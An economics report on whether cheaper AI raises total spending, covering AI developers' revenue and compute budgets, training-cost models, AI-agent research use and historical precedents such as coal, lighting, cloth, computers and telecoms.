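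### What the AI companies earned

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to its prospectus, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was more than that.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.72 billion | – |
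| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.84 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion |

Most of Anthropic's 47% revenue growth in the third quarter had happened by the end of July, so it is largely compatible with Ramp's flat figures. Anthropic was then earning about $5.4 billion a month, already 40% above its second-quarter average. Revenue grew by only 3–4% a month in August and September, according to calculations in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). A small difference from Ramp's figures is unsurprising, because Anthropic also sells to consumers and to customers outside America, whom Ramp doesn't cover.

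Anthropic would have needed another $1.44 billion to add as much revenue as it did in the second quarter. SaaStr blames price cuts more than the summer, citing an estimate by the financial blog ZeroHedge that the cuts cost about $600 million. That is about 40% of the shortfall. SaaStr also estimates that holidays in December cost about 3% of a quarter's revenue. A summer dip that large would account for another $500 million. On these figures, price cuts and holidays could have mattered about equally. However, ZeroHedge's estimate is second-hand, and it is unclear whether it allows for any extra use that the lower prices encouraged.

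Anthropic's customers differ far more in what they use than in the prices they pay. Business users who didn't use Claude Code averaged less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. A user who moves from the first group to the second increases their spending far more than a price cut plausibly would. However, the comparison doesn't show that giving everyone an agent would increase spending as much.

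The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. Its revenue jumped after it launched GPT-5.6 in July, probably in part because it took business from rivals, but its customers on Ramp spent less in November than in October.

Compute use can change even when spending on tokens stays flat, depending on why the price fell. Price cuts that come out of profits leave the compute per token unchanged, whereas cached text takes much less compute per token. Cheaper chips can't be the main reason prices fell in 2026, because Phillips reports that chip rental prices rose during the year. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter as its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

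The cloud companies had not cut their investment in response. Phillips reports that in October, Goldman Sachs expected the largest American ones to spend $800 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. The companies commit much of that money years before customers use the capacity, so their investment depends more on the demand they expect than on what businesses spent in August.

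## How much compute goes into making models better?

Most of the compute that Anthropic buys goes into developing models. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Revenue in the same period was about $16.3 billion, so the compute used to serve customers cost less than a fifth of revenue.

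Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference compute, a split of about 60 to 40. This estimate is rougher because it relies on press reports of the company's projections and derives inference spending from a reported profit margin. If it is about right, Anthropic's compute bill was $5.5 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025, and serving customers accounted for at most $1.6 billion of the increase. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the bill kept rising, to 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

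Research and development includes experiments, failed attempts and the production of artificial training data, as well as the final training runs that produce the models on sale. The final runs are probably the smaller part. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $140 million. Ten of them would cost $1.4 billion, less than a third of the $4.5 billion or more that Anthropic spent on development in those six months. Final runs would make up half of the total only if Anthropic had spent roughly another $1 billion on them for its largest models.

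The leading developers, including xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, also probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had 10–15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These estimates are tentative, partly because Google and Meta use the same kinds of chips to choose which posts and adverts people see. Other chips run open-weight models or generate images and video. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so its share is rising.

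### Why rivals pay for a small lead

Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described the policy in an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. This policy makes sense if falling behind would hurt the company more than serving customers less well.

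In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained when companies behave like this. A sunk cost is money a company can't recover after spending it. Technology sets some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest factory that can compete. Sutton called others, such as advertising and research, endogenous because companies choose how much to spend on them.

Training is a one-off cost, so it pays off more in a larger market. Suppose an improvement would win a developer an extra 2% of all spending on AI. That is worth $200 million a year in a $10 billion market and $2 billion in a $100 billion market, so developers in the larger market will pay for improvements that weren't worth making in the smaller one. As competitors do the same, each has to spend more to keep up.

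A contest much simpler than Sutton's own models shows how far this can go. Two developers compete for a market that yields a profit of V before research costs, and each one's share of the market equals its share of their combined research spending. A developer that spends *x* while its rival spends *y* makes:

**Profit = V × x ÷ (x + y) − x**

Each of the two competitors does best by spending a quarter of V, the value of the market. If V is $40 billion, each spends $10 billion and gets half the market, the same share as if both had spent $1. If V grows tenfold, so does the spending.

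Sutton's theory also predicts that such markets stay concentrated as they grow. The leading companies respond to a bigger market by spending more on quality or advertising, and few others can afford to match them. In markets where this spending brings no advantage, growth makes room for more companies. Sutton found this pattern in a study of 20 food and drink industries in six countries, where the escalating spending was on advertising.

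Parts of the AI market fit the theory well. Zhang and colleagues found that a large lead in capability multiplies a model's share of tokens by about fifteen, which suggests that small leads are valuable too. But the theory fits less well if programmers and translators want different models, because a specialized developer can then survive without matching the leader's budget. Leads in AI are also brief. If a model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, each lead earns less, and developers have to keep paying for new ones.

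### The most profitable training budget

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) works out how much a developer should spend on training to maximize profit. It assumes the developer has no competitors, so any growth in spending comes from efficiency or demand rather than competition.

In their theory, each customer needs a minimum level of quality before a model is any use. A better model clears the bar for more customers, so the developer can charge more:

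**Price per token = ω × f(quality) − δ × tokens sold**

Here ω (omega) scales how much customers will pay, and δ (delta) is how much the price must drop to sell one more token. The function *f* turns quality into value, and its shape depends on γ (gamma). If γ is −1, value rises in proportion to quality. If γ is 0, each 1% improvement in quality adds the same amount of value. If γ is above 0, value approaches a ceiling.

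Quality depends on the number of parameters, *n*, and the amount of training data, *d*. More of one is useless without more of the other:

**Quality = the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^β**

The multipliers *a* and *b* measure how much quality a developer gets from its parameters and data, so better methods raise them. The exponents α and β are both about 0.3, so doubling the compute in a training run raises quality by only about 11%. Training takes 6*nd* operations and serving *t* tokens takes 2*nt*. With chips that do E operations per dollar, the developer's total cost is:

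**Cost = (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E**

A bigger training run lets the developer charge more and sell more tokens, but a larger model costs more to serve. At the best training budget, another dollar of training adds a dollar to the profit from sales.

Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on this budget instead of exact values. If we ignore serving costs, the theory has a simple solution for models well above the lowest quality that any customer would accept. The table shows how the best training budget, in dollars, changes if chips or methods become twice as efficient, halving the cost of a given result, or if customers want twice as many tokens at every price.

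| How value rises with quality | Efficiency doubles | Demand doubles |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (γ = −1) | up 35% | up 169% |
| Equally for each 1% gain (γ = 0) | up slightly | slightly more than doubles |
| Towards a ceiling (γ = 1) | down 9% | up 83% |

Efficiency gains raise the budget substantially only if customers keep valuing further improvements. The middle row is close to Amodei's example, in which a compute multiplier produced a better model but did not change the best budget. In every row, growth in demand matters far more than growth in efficiency, which is Sutton's point about market size.

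The result changes if developers run out of training data. The amount of data then determines the best model size, so chips that do twice as much per dollar halve the cost of training. Methods that get more out of the same data raise that cost, because they justify a larger model, but methods that get more out of each parameter lower it. Doubling the data would about double the best model size, and so require about four times the compute.

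Hao and Merrill also test whether training budgets are growing faster than is profitable. They use three trends from Epoch AI: each year, training compute grows fivefold, chips do 37% more operations per dollar, and better methods make training three times as efficient. Their upper limit on compute growth is 4.11-fold a year if γ is 0 and 7.59-fold if γ is −1. They conclude that fivefold growth is too fast unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, which would mean that value rises almost in proportion to quality.

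That comparison mixes two units, because the limits are in dollars and the fivefold trend is in operations. Because computing is getting cheaper, fivefold growth in operations means spending grows about 3.65-fold, which is under both limits.

But the limits are too generous, because Hao and Merrill's calculation treats a year of better methods as raising quality by 73% for the same compute. By their own formula, a threefold saving in compute raises quality by only about 18%. With that corrected, efficiency gains in the simplified solution raise the best budget about 1.8-fold a year if γ is −1, and only slowly if γ is 0.

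Efficiency alone therefore can't justify the growth in training budgets, but efficiency and rising demand together might. Demand at a given price and quality would have to grow about 60% a year if γ is −1, and nearly as fast as the training budget if γ is 0. Competition could push spending higher still, and so could a belief that value rises faster than quality. Altman has come close to claiming this, while Hao and Merrill assume it is false.

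### Are training runs still growing?

The fivefold trend covers the period since 2020, but the evidence for its most recent part is thin. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) finds that almost none of the past year's leading models have even a rough estimate of their training compute. The estimates that exist can be wrong by a factor of up to 30.

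Kaplan's figures suggest that Anthropic has fallen below the trend of fivefold growth in training compute each year. In early 2025 the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). If 3.7 Sonnet used 3 × 10^25 operations, its successors would have used 1.5 × 10^26 after a year on that trend. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, including some that were the most capable models at the time.

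Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the low figure includes later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that "most" still leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Other developers may also have kept scaling up. At the rate assumed above, 100,000 H100s would do 10^26 operations in about 29 days. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, so that run could easily have exceeded 10^26 operations.

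Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better methods. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it does.

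Anthropic's own data show that models can improve a lot after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. These gains didn't require better pretraining, but the reinforcement learning behind them takes compute too.

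Stronger evidence for better methods comes from OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute alone could hardly have caused this. If fivefold annual growth in compute produced the earlier decline, and each further fivefold increase had the same effect, compute would have to grow 78,000-fold a year (5^7) to produce the recent decline. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on more programming data could explain part of the improvement. The rise in capability scores hasn't sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

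Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year even though most of its final training runs remain modest, so much of the money must be going into other development work. The claim that developers put their savings into larger training runs is therefore too narrow, at least for Anthropic, but its spending still supports the broader argument that developers use their savings to improve model quality.

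Finding better methods can take a lot of compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods barely help in small training runs but help much more in large ones. In his made-up example, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale might well give up on it.

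### Research by AI agents

Developers have also become heavy users of their own models. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than twice what Jensen Huang thought a well-paid engineer should use in a year.

The compute behind those tokens costs OpenAI much less than the list price. If it costs less than a fifth as much, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, the median researcher's tokens cost OpenAI under $450 a day. At that rate, tokens for 1,000 researchers would cost about $110 million a year. Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the agents' tokens would be about 0.2% of that. The true share could be well above 0.2%, since a few very heavy users would raise the average without changing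 the median.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that pace, spending of $110 million a year would exceed $50 billion a year after nine months, so growth will have to slow or agents will take compute from other uses.

Anthropic estimates that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If half of its third-quarter compute bill went on research and development, 12% of that half would be about $600 million. Anthropic's figure is much higher than OpenAI's, possibly because it counts the experiments that agents run as well as the tokens they use.

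Those experiments could use more compute than the tokens. According to OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. A researcher whose agents prepare ten experiments a week instead of two needs five times as much compute to run them, unless the agents also make each experiment smaller.

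## What happened to spending when earlier technologies became cheaper?

AI has been getting cheaper for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether spending on it will level off. Lighting, cloth, steel and computers got cheaper for many decades. Spending on them grew at first, sometimes enormously, then levelled off or shrank relative to the economy while the cost was still falling.

### Coal

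In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain would run short of cheap coal. He predicted that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain burn more coal, and called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect, as many people did, that they would stretch the supply.

Jevons reasoned that an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron then falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the original ones saved. He admitted that this might not happen within every industry, but he expected cheap iron to stimulate other industries that burned coal too.

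Jevons's best evidence comes from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount and total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown at least 30-fold. Efficiency doesn't explain all of that growth, because engineers were also finding new uses for iron in railways, ships, bridges, water pipes and factory machinery. Jevons quotes a writer who attributes the growth only "in some part" to the hot blast, the technique that saved the coal.

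Jevons's figures for steam engines are less useful, because he gives no matching figures for how much coal the engines burned. The average engine did nearly ten times as much work per bushel of coal in 1859 as in 1769, or about seven times as much if, as he suspected, the later bushel was heavier. But the engine's history does show how efficiency can create demand. Jevons wrote that Thomas Savery's early engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". It wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it.

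Some of the demand for coal also came from shipowners who wanted reliability. Although wind is free, they were switching to steam because steamships kept to a timetable. A steam-powered coal ship cost five times as much to build as a sailing ship of the same tonnage. One such steamship made 57 voyages to London in a year with a crew of 21, work that would have taken 16 sailing ships and 144 men. If the sailing ships were the same size as the steamship, it cost less than a third as much to build as all 16 of them.

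Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of Britain's coal. Most of their heat went up the chimney, and he thought that coal saved there would mostly stay saved. A family with a warm house has little reason to buy more heat, whereas a factory owner with a cheaper engine can find more work for it.

Jevons's forecast for coal proved wrong. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* identifies his main mistake as treating coal as the only possible source of industrial energy, when oil and hydroelectric power later supplied much of it. The Scottish figures also measure tons of coal, not money, so they show that coal use rose but not how spending on it changed.

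### Lighting

Lighting has a much longer record of price, use and income. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) compiled British figures from candle, gas, kerosene and electricity records, measuring light in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt bulb about 700, so a million lumen-hours is the light from one such bulb burning continuously for about two months.

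Multiplying their prices by use per person gives the spending figures below, all in pounds at 2000 prices.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

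In nineteenth-century Britain, the price of light fell 32-fold and spending on it per person rose sevenfold. In the twentieth century, the price fell another 100-fold and spending per person halved, even though people became five times richer. By 2000, the average Briton used as much light as two 60-watt bulbs produce burning day and night, counting offices and streets as well as homes.

Fouquet and Pearson estimated how strongly people responded to price and income in overlapping 50-year periods, then averaged the results. Their estimate of price elasticity is about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaks at 1.7 in the 1860s, and is below one from the 1900s onwards. Estimated income elasticity peaks at 3.3 in the late nineteenth century and falls to 0.3 by 2000.

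The peak elasticity estimates are probably too high. Between 1850 and 1900 the price fell about tenfold and use per person rose 20-fold. A price elasticity of 1.5 would have raised use more than 30-fold even if incomes had not doubled. Fouquet and Pearson also discarded their income elasticity estimates for part of the mid-century because they were large and negative, and they warn that the results could be artefacts of the method.

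The evidence that the price elasticity fell from above one to below one is much stronger. If rising incomes increased use per person proportionally, the elasticity was about 1.4 over the nineteenth century as a whole. For the twentieth century, it was only 0.85 even if lower prices caused the entire increase in use.

Lower prices accounted for most of the growth in demand for lighting, but better quality also contributed. Gas lamps were less likely than candles to cause fires, which lowered insurance costs, and kerosene lamps were portable. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light also became much more valuable once there was enough of it for people to work, study and socialise after dark. Beyond that point, extra light added less and less value.

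### Cloth, steel and cars

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen found a similar change in three American industries. He describes the elasticities as very rough.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 10% price cut would have about doubled car sales at the 1910 elasticity, but raised them by less than 2% at the 2007 elasticity.

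Bessen explains the change with a model in which people have many possible uses for a product and buy it for every use worth more than the price. When cloth is expensive, people buy only essential clothes. As it gets cheaper they buy more clothes, and then curtains. The elasticity at a price *p* is:

**Elasticity = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p))**

F(p) is the share of all possible uses worth less than the price p, and f(p) measures how many are worth almost exactly p. When the price is high, buyers pay for few uses, so each price cut adds many new ones relative to those they already pay for. Once buyers pay for nearly every use, few are left to add.

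Suppose a product has 100 million possible uses worth $1 on average, many worth little and a few worth much more. If these values follow an exponential distribution, one of the shapes Bessen considers, the results are as follows.

| Price | Uses served | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 1.8 million | $7.3 million | 4 |
| $2.00 | 13.5 million | $27.1 million | 2 |
| $1.00 | 36.8 million | $36.8 million | 1 |
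| $0.50 | 60.7 million | $30.3 million | 0.5 |
| $0.10 | 90.5 million | $9.0 million | 0.1 |

Spending therefore rises and then falls as the price comes down, even though buyers' preferences never change.

Bessen studied jobs, but in his model employment also tracks spending. Competition keeps the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker, so customers' total spending equals the wage bill. In real industries, employment tracks spending only roughly, because companies also pay for materials and machines, and some jobs were lost to imports. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

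He makes a good case that price mattered more than income. The price of cloth fell about a thousandfold between 1810 and 2011 while income per person rose 30-fold, and cloth consumption rose sharply after the power loom arrived in 1814. Steel consumption did the same after the Bessemer process, as did car consumption after Ford's assembly line. The model fits the data closely, but this is weak support because smooth long-run trends are easy to fit. The model also leaves out new products, which can add uses that nobody had before.

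Cloth took two centuries to become a thousand times cheaper. The price of AI at a fixed level of ability would fall that far in three to four and a half years if it dropped 5- to 10-fold a year. If the set of uses stayed the same, demand for AI could go from largely unmet to saturated within a few years. For spending to keep growing, better models would have to add valuable uses about as fast as falling prices saturated demand for the old ones.

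### Computers

Computing is the closest precedent, because buyers got both cheaper calculations and better machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) finds that the cost of a standard calculation fell about seven-trillionfold between hand calculation and 2006. It compares 253 devices, using addition to test the earliest and more complex tasks to test modern computers.

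Most of that fall came after 1945. Nordhaus's trend rates imply that the cost of computing fell about 2.8 trillionfold from 1945 to 2006, while comparing typical machines of the 1940s with those of 2000–2006 gives a fall of about 190 billionfold. Coyle and Hampton (2023) find in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost kept falling quickly, though more slowly after the mid-2010s.

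American businesses' investment in computers rose from about $0.2 billion in 1960 to a peak annual rate of $106 billion in 2000, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*, a government series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Epoch AI puts spending on computing at about 1% of GDP in 2000. Business investment in computers then fell by more than a quarter in just over two years, and in mid-2017 it was still slightly below its 2000 peak, before adjusting for inflation.

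Computing power kept getting cheaper during those years. At Nordhaus's trend rate, the cost per calculation fell about 45-fold between the 2000 peak and the end of 2006. By then, businesses were buying about 40 times as much computing power a year as in 2000, for 12% less money. Epoch AI suggests the market had become saturated, since someone who already has a good phone gets little from a second one.

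Some of the money also went to other parts of the industry. Investment in all information-processing equipment and software was 4.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, close to its peak of 4.6% in late 2000 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), but computers had become a smaller part of that total.

Price alone also explains the earlier growth poorly. The table combines Nordhaus's trend rates with the investment series.

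| Decade | Fall in cost per calculation | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | 38-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 9-fold | 9.4-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 1,700-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1995–2005 | 440-fold | 1.3-fold |

Spending on computers grew fastest between 1975 and 1985, the decade when the cost of a calculation fell most slowly. Consumer prices doubled in that time, but spending rose nearly fivefold even after adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus could not explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the decades is too wide to be the result of rounding. The most likely explanation for the growth in spending is the personal computer. Apple and IBM had created a new use for calculations, which brought in millions of people who had never had a computer of their own.

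### How price indices count better machines

IBM's 1981 personal computer had 16 kilobytes of user memory, according to Human Progress' *Vastly cheaper computation*. Twenty years later that much computing cost almost nothing, but big manufacturers were selling far more powerful computers at broadly similar prices instead of the same machine for pennies. Buyers therefore got most of the progress as better computers rather than lower prices.

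Suppose a new $2,000 computer does twice as much as the $2,000 model it replaces. A statistician who counts machines records no change in price, while one who adjusts for quality records that the price has halved and the quantity has doubled. Both record spending of $2,000 per machine.

US government statisticians adjust for improvements in quality when they measure the quantity of computers that businesses buy. Their index, set at 100 for 2017, rounds to 0.000 for 1959 in FRED's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*. Businesses did buy computers in 1959, but those machines had almost no computing power by modern standards.

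The choice of measure can greatly change the estimated price change. Official statisticians tended to value a computer's components, such as its speed and memory, while Nordhaus measured the work it could do and found markedly steeper price falls. The difference is even larger for light. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) calculated that traditional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800.

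A quality-adjusted price falls when a product improves but its list price stays the same. An analyst who uses quality-adjusted prices will attribute some growth in spending to lower prices, while one who uses list prices will attribute the same growth to better quality, and both accounts are consistent with the spending. Buyers of personal computers could get last year's performance for much less or better performance for about the same price, as buyers of AI models can today.

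The recent surge in computer investment doesn't look like a response to lower prices, at least in the official data. Investment reached an annual rate of $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost four times the 2000 peak. In the first quarter, investment was 73.3% higher than a year earlier, while the quality-adjusted quantity was up 65.4%, according to FRED's *Real gross private domestic investment*. Together, these figures imply that quality-adjusted prices rose by about 5%. The official index may miss some of the improvement in AI chips, since Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Even so, a large and sudden fall in hardware prices can't explain such rapid growth in spending.

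Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) estimates that share at about 1.5% in early 2026, up from about 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. The estimate includes data-centre buildings and networking as well as computers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% figure for 2000.

### The telecom boom

American telecom companies' investment rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, as they laid fibre-optic cable for the internet traffic they expected. Traffic did grow, but they built far too much, and in 2002 less than 3% of the fibre was in use. Engineers had meanwhile learned to send many signals down a single fibre, so existing cables could carry much more. Prices collapsed, and several heavily indebted companies went bankrupt.

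Rising use doesn't protect a seller from falling prices. If traffic on a cable doubles in a year and the price per unit of traffic falls by two thirds, revenue falls by a third while the debt on the cable stays the same. Efficiency gains can make this worse by adding to supply just as new capacity opens.

Chip rental prices rose during 2026, which suggests that AI data centres have less idle capacity than the fibre networks did. The financing looks less reassuring. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that five of the largest builders were on track to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Idle AI chips also become outdated much sooner than unused fibre, which stayed useful for many years and benefited later internet companies.

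### When rebound is small

In energy economics, a rebound of 20% means that extra use cancels a fifth of the expected saving. A rebound above 100% is called a Jevons paradox, or backfire. Fouquet and Pearson point out that simple forecasts often rest on an unstated assumption about the rebound. Expecting a 10% efficiency gain to cut energy use by 10% assumes a price elasticity of zero, while expecting energy use to stay the same assumes an elasticity of one.

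Fuel economy in cars is a counterexample to the Jevons paradox. Epoch AI notes that more efficient cars tend to reduce drivers' costs without raising total fuel use. If fuel economy doubles and the elasticity of driving with respect to fuel economy is 0.2, people drive 15% further and use 43% less fuel. The response is small partly because a trip still takes the driver's time, and fuel is only part of the cost of running a car. Manufacturers can also use a better engine to sell a heavier or faster car, which uses the saving to improve quality without increasing the distance driven.

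Income can affect demand more than the technology does. Studies that Fouquet and Pearson review put the rebound for household lighting at 5–20% in richer households, which already had enough light, but at 50–200% in poor rural homes in India. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) finds a similar pattern across energy services in Britain, where demand responded most strongly to income at middle levels of development.

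Economists still disagree about rebound across a whole economy. Most modern studies find that efficiency reduces energy use overall, according to Epoch AI, but many of them follow one product and miss the indirect effects central to Jevons's argument. For example, cheaper steam power lowered the cost of iron, and cheaper iron lowered the cost of railways, which carried more coal. Historical accounts include these effects, but also population growth, rising incomes and unrelated inventions. Nobody can observe Victorian Britain without the efficient steam engine, so the data alone can't settle the disagreement.

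One proposed compromise is that radical inventions such as the steam engine produce large rebounds, while refinements to existing machines produce small ones. Fouquet and Pearson mention this idea, and nineteenth-century freight, passenger transport and lighting seem to fit it. However, it is hard to tell in advance which kind a new invention is. A cheaper chatbot looks like a refinement, but an agent that can do an engineer's work for a day looks more like a radical invention.

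### What separates the cases

The figures below are approximate. Those for cloth and computers come partly from the calculations above, and the growth in computer spending is not adjusted for inflation.

| Case | Unit cost | Use | Spending | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal in Scottish iron, before 1865 | Coal per ton of iron down over 3-fold | Coal up 10-fold | Unknown | Cheaper iron and new uses for it |
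| British lighting, 1800–1900 | Down 32-fold | Up 580-fold | Up 18-fold | Price, helped by better lamps and population growth |
| British lighting, 1900–2000 | Down 100-fold | Up 74-fold | Down 26% | Price and income, with demand near saturation |
| American cotton cloth, 1800s | Labour per yard down 30-fold | Up 100-fold | Up 3-fold relative to wages | Price |
| American computers, 1960–2000 | Down 100 million-fold | Up roughly 10 billion-fold | Up 540-fold | New kinds of computer, made possible by lower cost |
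| American computers, 2000–2006 | Down 45-fold | Up 40-fold | Down 12% | Price, with few new uses |
| American telecoms, 1995–2002 | Fell steeply | Grew, but far below capacity | Investment up 2.6-fold, then collapsed | Expected demand |
| Fuel economy in cars | Fuel per mile down | Miles up a little | Fuel spending down | Price, with little unmet demand |

Spending on earlier technologies grew where people had many uses that they couldn't yet afford or that the technology couldn't yet serve. AI meets this condition. The heaviest users on Ramp spend hundreds of times as much per employee as the median firm, so most companies could do much more with AI if they found the work worthwhile. But spending stayed flat when prices fell in late summer 2026, which suggests that many of these uses depend more on better models or new software than on lower prices.

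Demand has probably begun to saturate in some parts of the market. A person who asks a chatbot for trivia or a translation won't ask ten times as often if answers cost a tenth as much. Demand for agents has more room to grow because one person can give them hours of work, although people still need to supervise them. Bessen expected demand for AI to respond strongly to lower prices where it served large unmet needs, and weakly where people already had most of what they wanted.

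Demand also grows for longer when a technology can replace something expensive. Steam replaced horses, sails and human muscle, and AI can replace some paid human work, which is a much larger market than software. But a cheap model that does the job could also replace a frontier model, just as oil replaced coal while demand for energy was still growing. That would hurt the frontier model's developer even if total use of AI kept rising.

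The strongest reason to expect AI to differ from earlier technologies is that its quality can still improve a lot. A lumen-hour is the same from any lamp, so once a room was bright enough, a better bulb mostly lowered the bill. AI models still fail at many jobs that buyers would pay for, especially long ones, so AI has more in common with computing in 1980 than with lighting in 1950. However, businesses stopped increasing their spending on computers after 2000, even though computers kept improving quickly. The improvements had become worth less to buyers, and the same could happen with AI while its test scores are still rising.

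## Will the price of AI stay low?

Token prices fell in 2026, but the cost of renting the chips that produce tokens rose. Phillips takes this as a sign that lasting profits are unlikely soon. If costs keep rising, sellers will have to charge more, accept lower margins or find cheaper ways to produce tokens.

### Is there enough capacity?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce and compared the result with rough measures of demand. The estimate covers 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, in racks of 72 chips.

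The chips handle a request in two stages. They first process all the input tokens at once, which takes a lot of calculation. They then generate the output one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. Whichever takes longer, the calculation or the memory traffic, limits the chips' speed.

Fetching the parameters once serves every user whose request is on the rack at that moment, so sharing a rack makes tokens cheaper. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch's basic formula for the time a rack needs to answer B users together is:

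**Time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B (calculation) and 869 + 0.5 × B (memory traffic)**

Memory access and calculation take equal time when the rack serves 869 users. With fewer users, the rack spends time waiting for memory, and another user adds little delay. Its output rises from about 109,000 tokens a second for 100 users to about 667,000 for 869. Above 869 users, calculation limits the speed, and another user only makes everyone wait longer.

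Long requests take much more calculation, so fewer users can share a rack efficiently. With 25,000 input tokens, typical for a coding agent, calculation becomes the limit at only 130 users.

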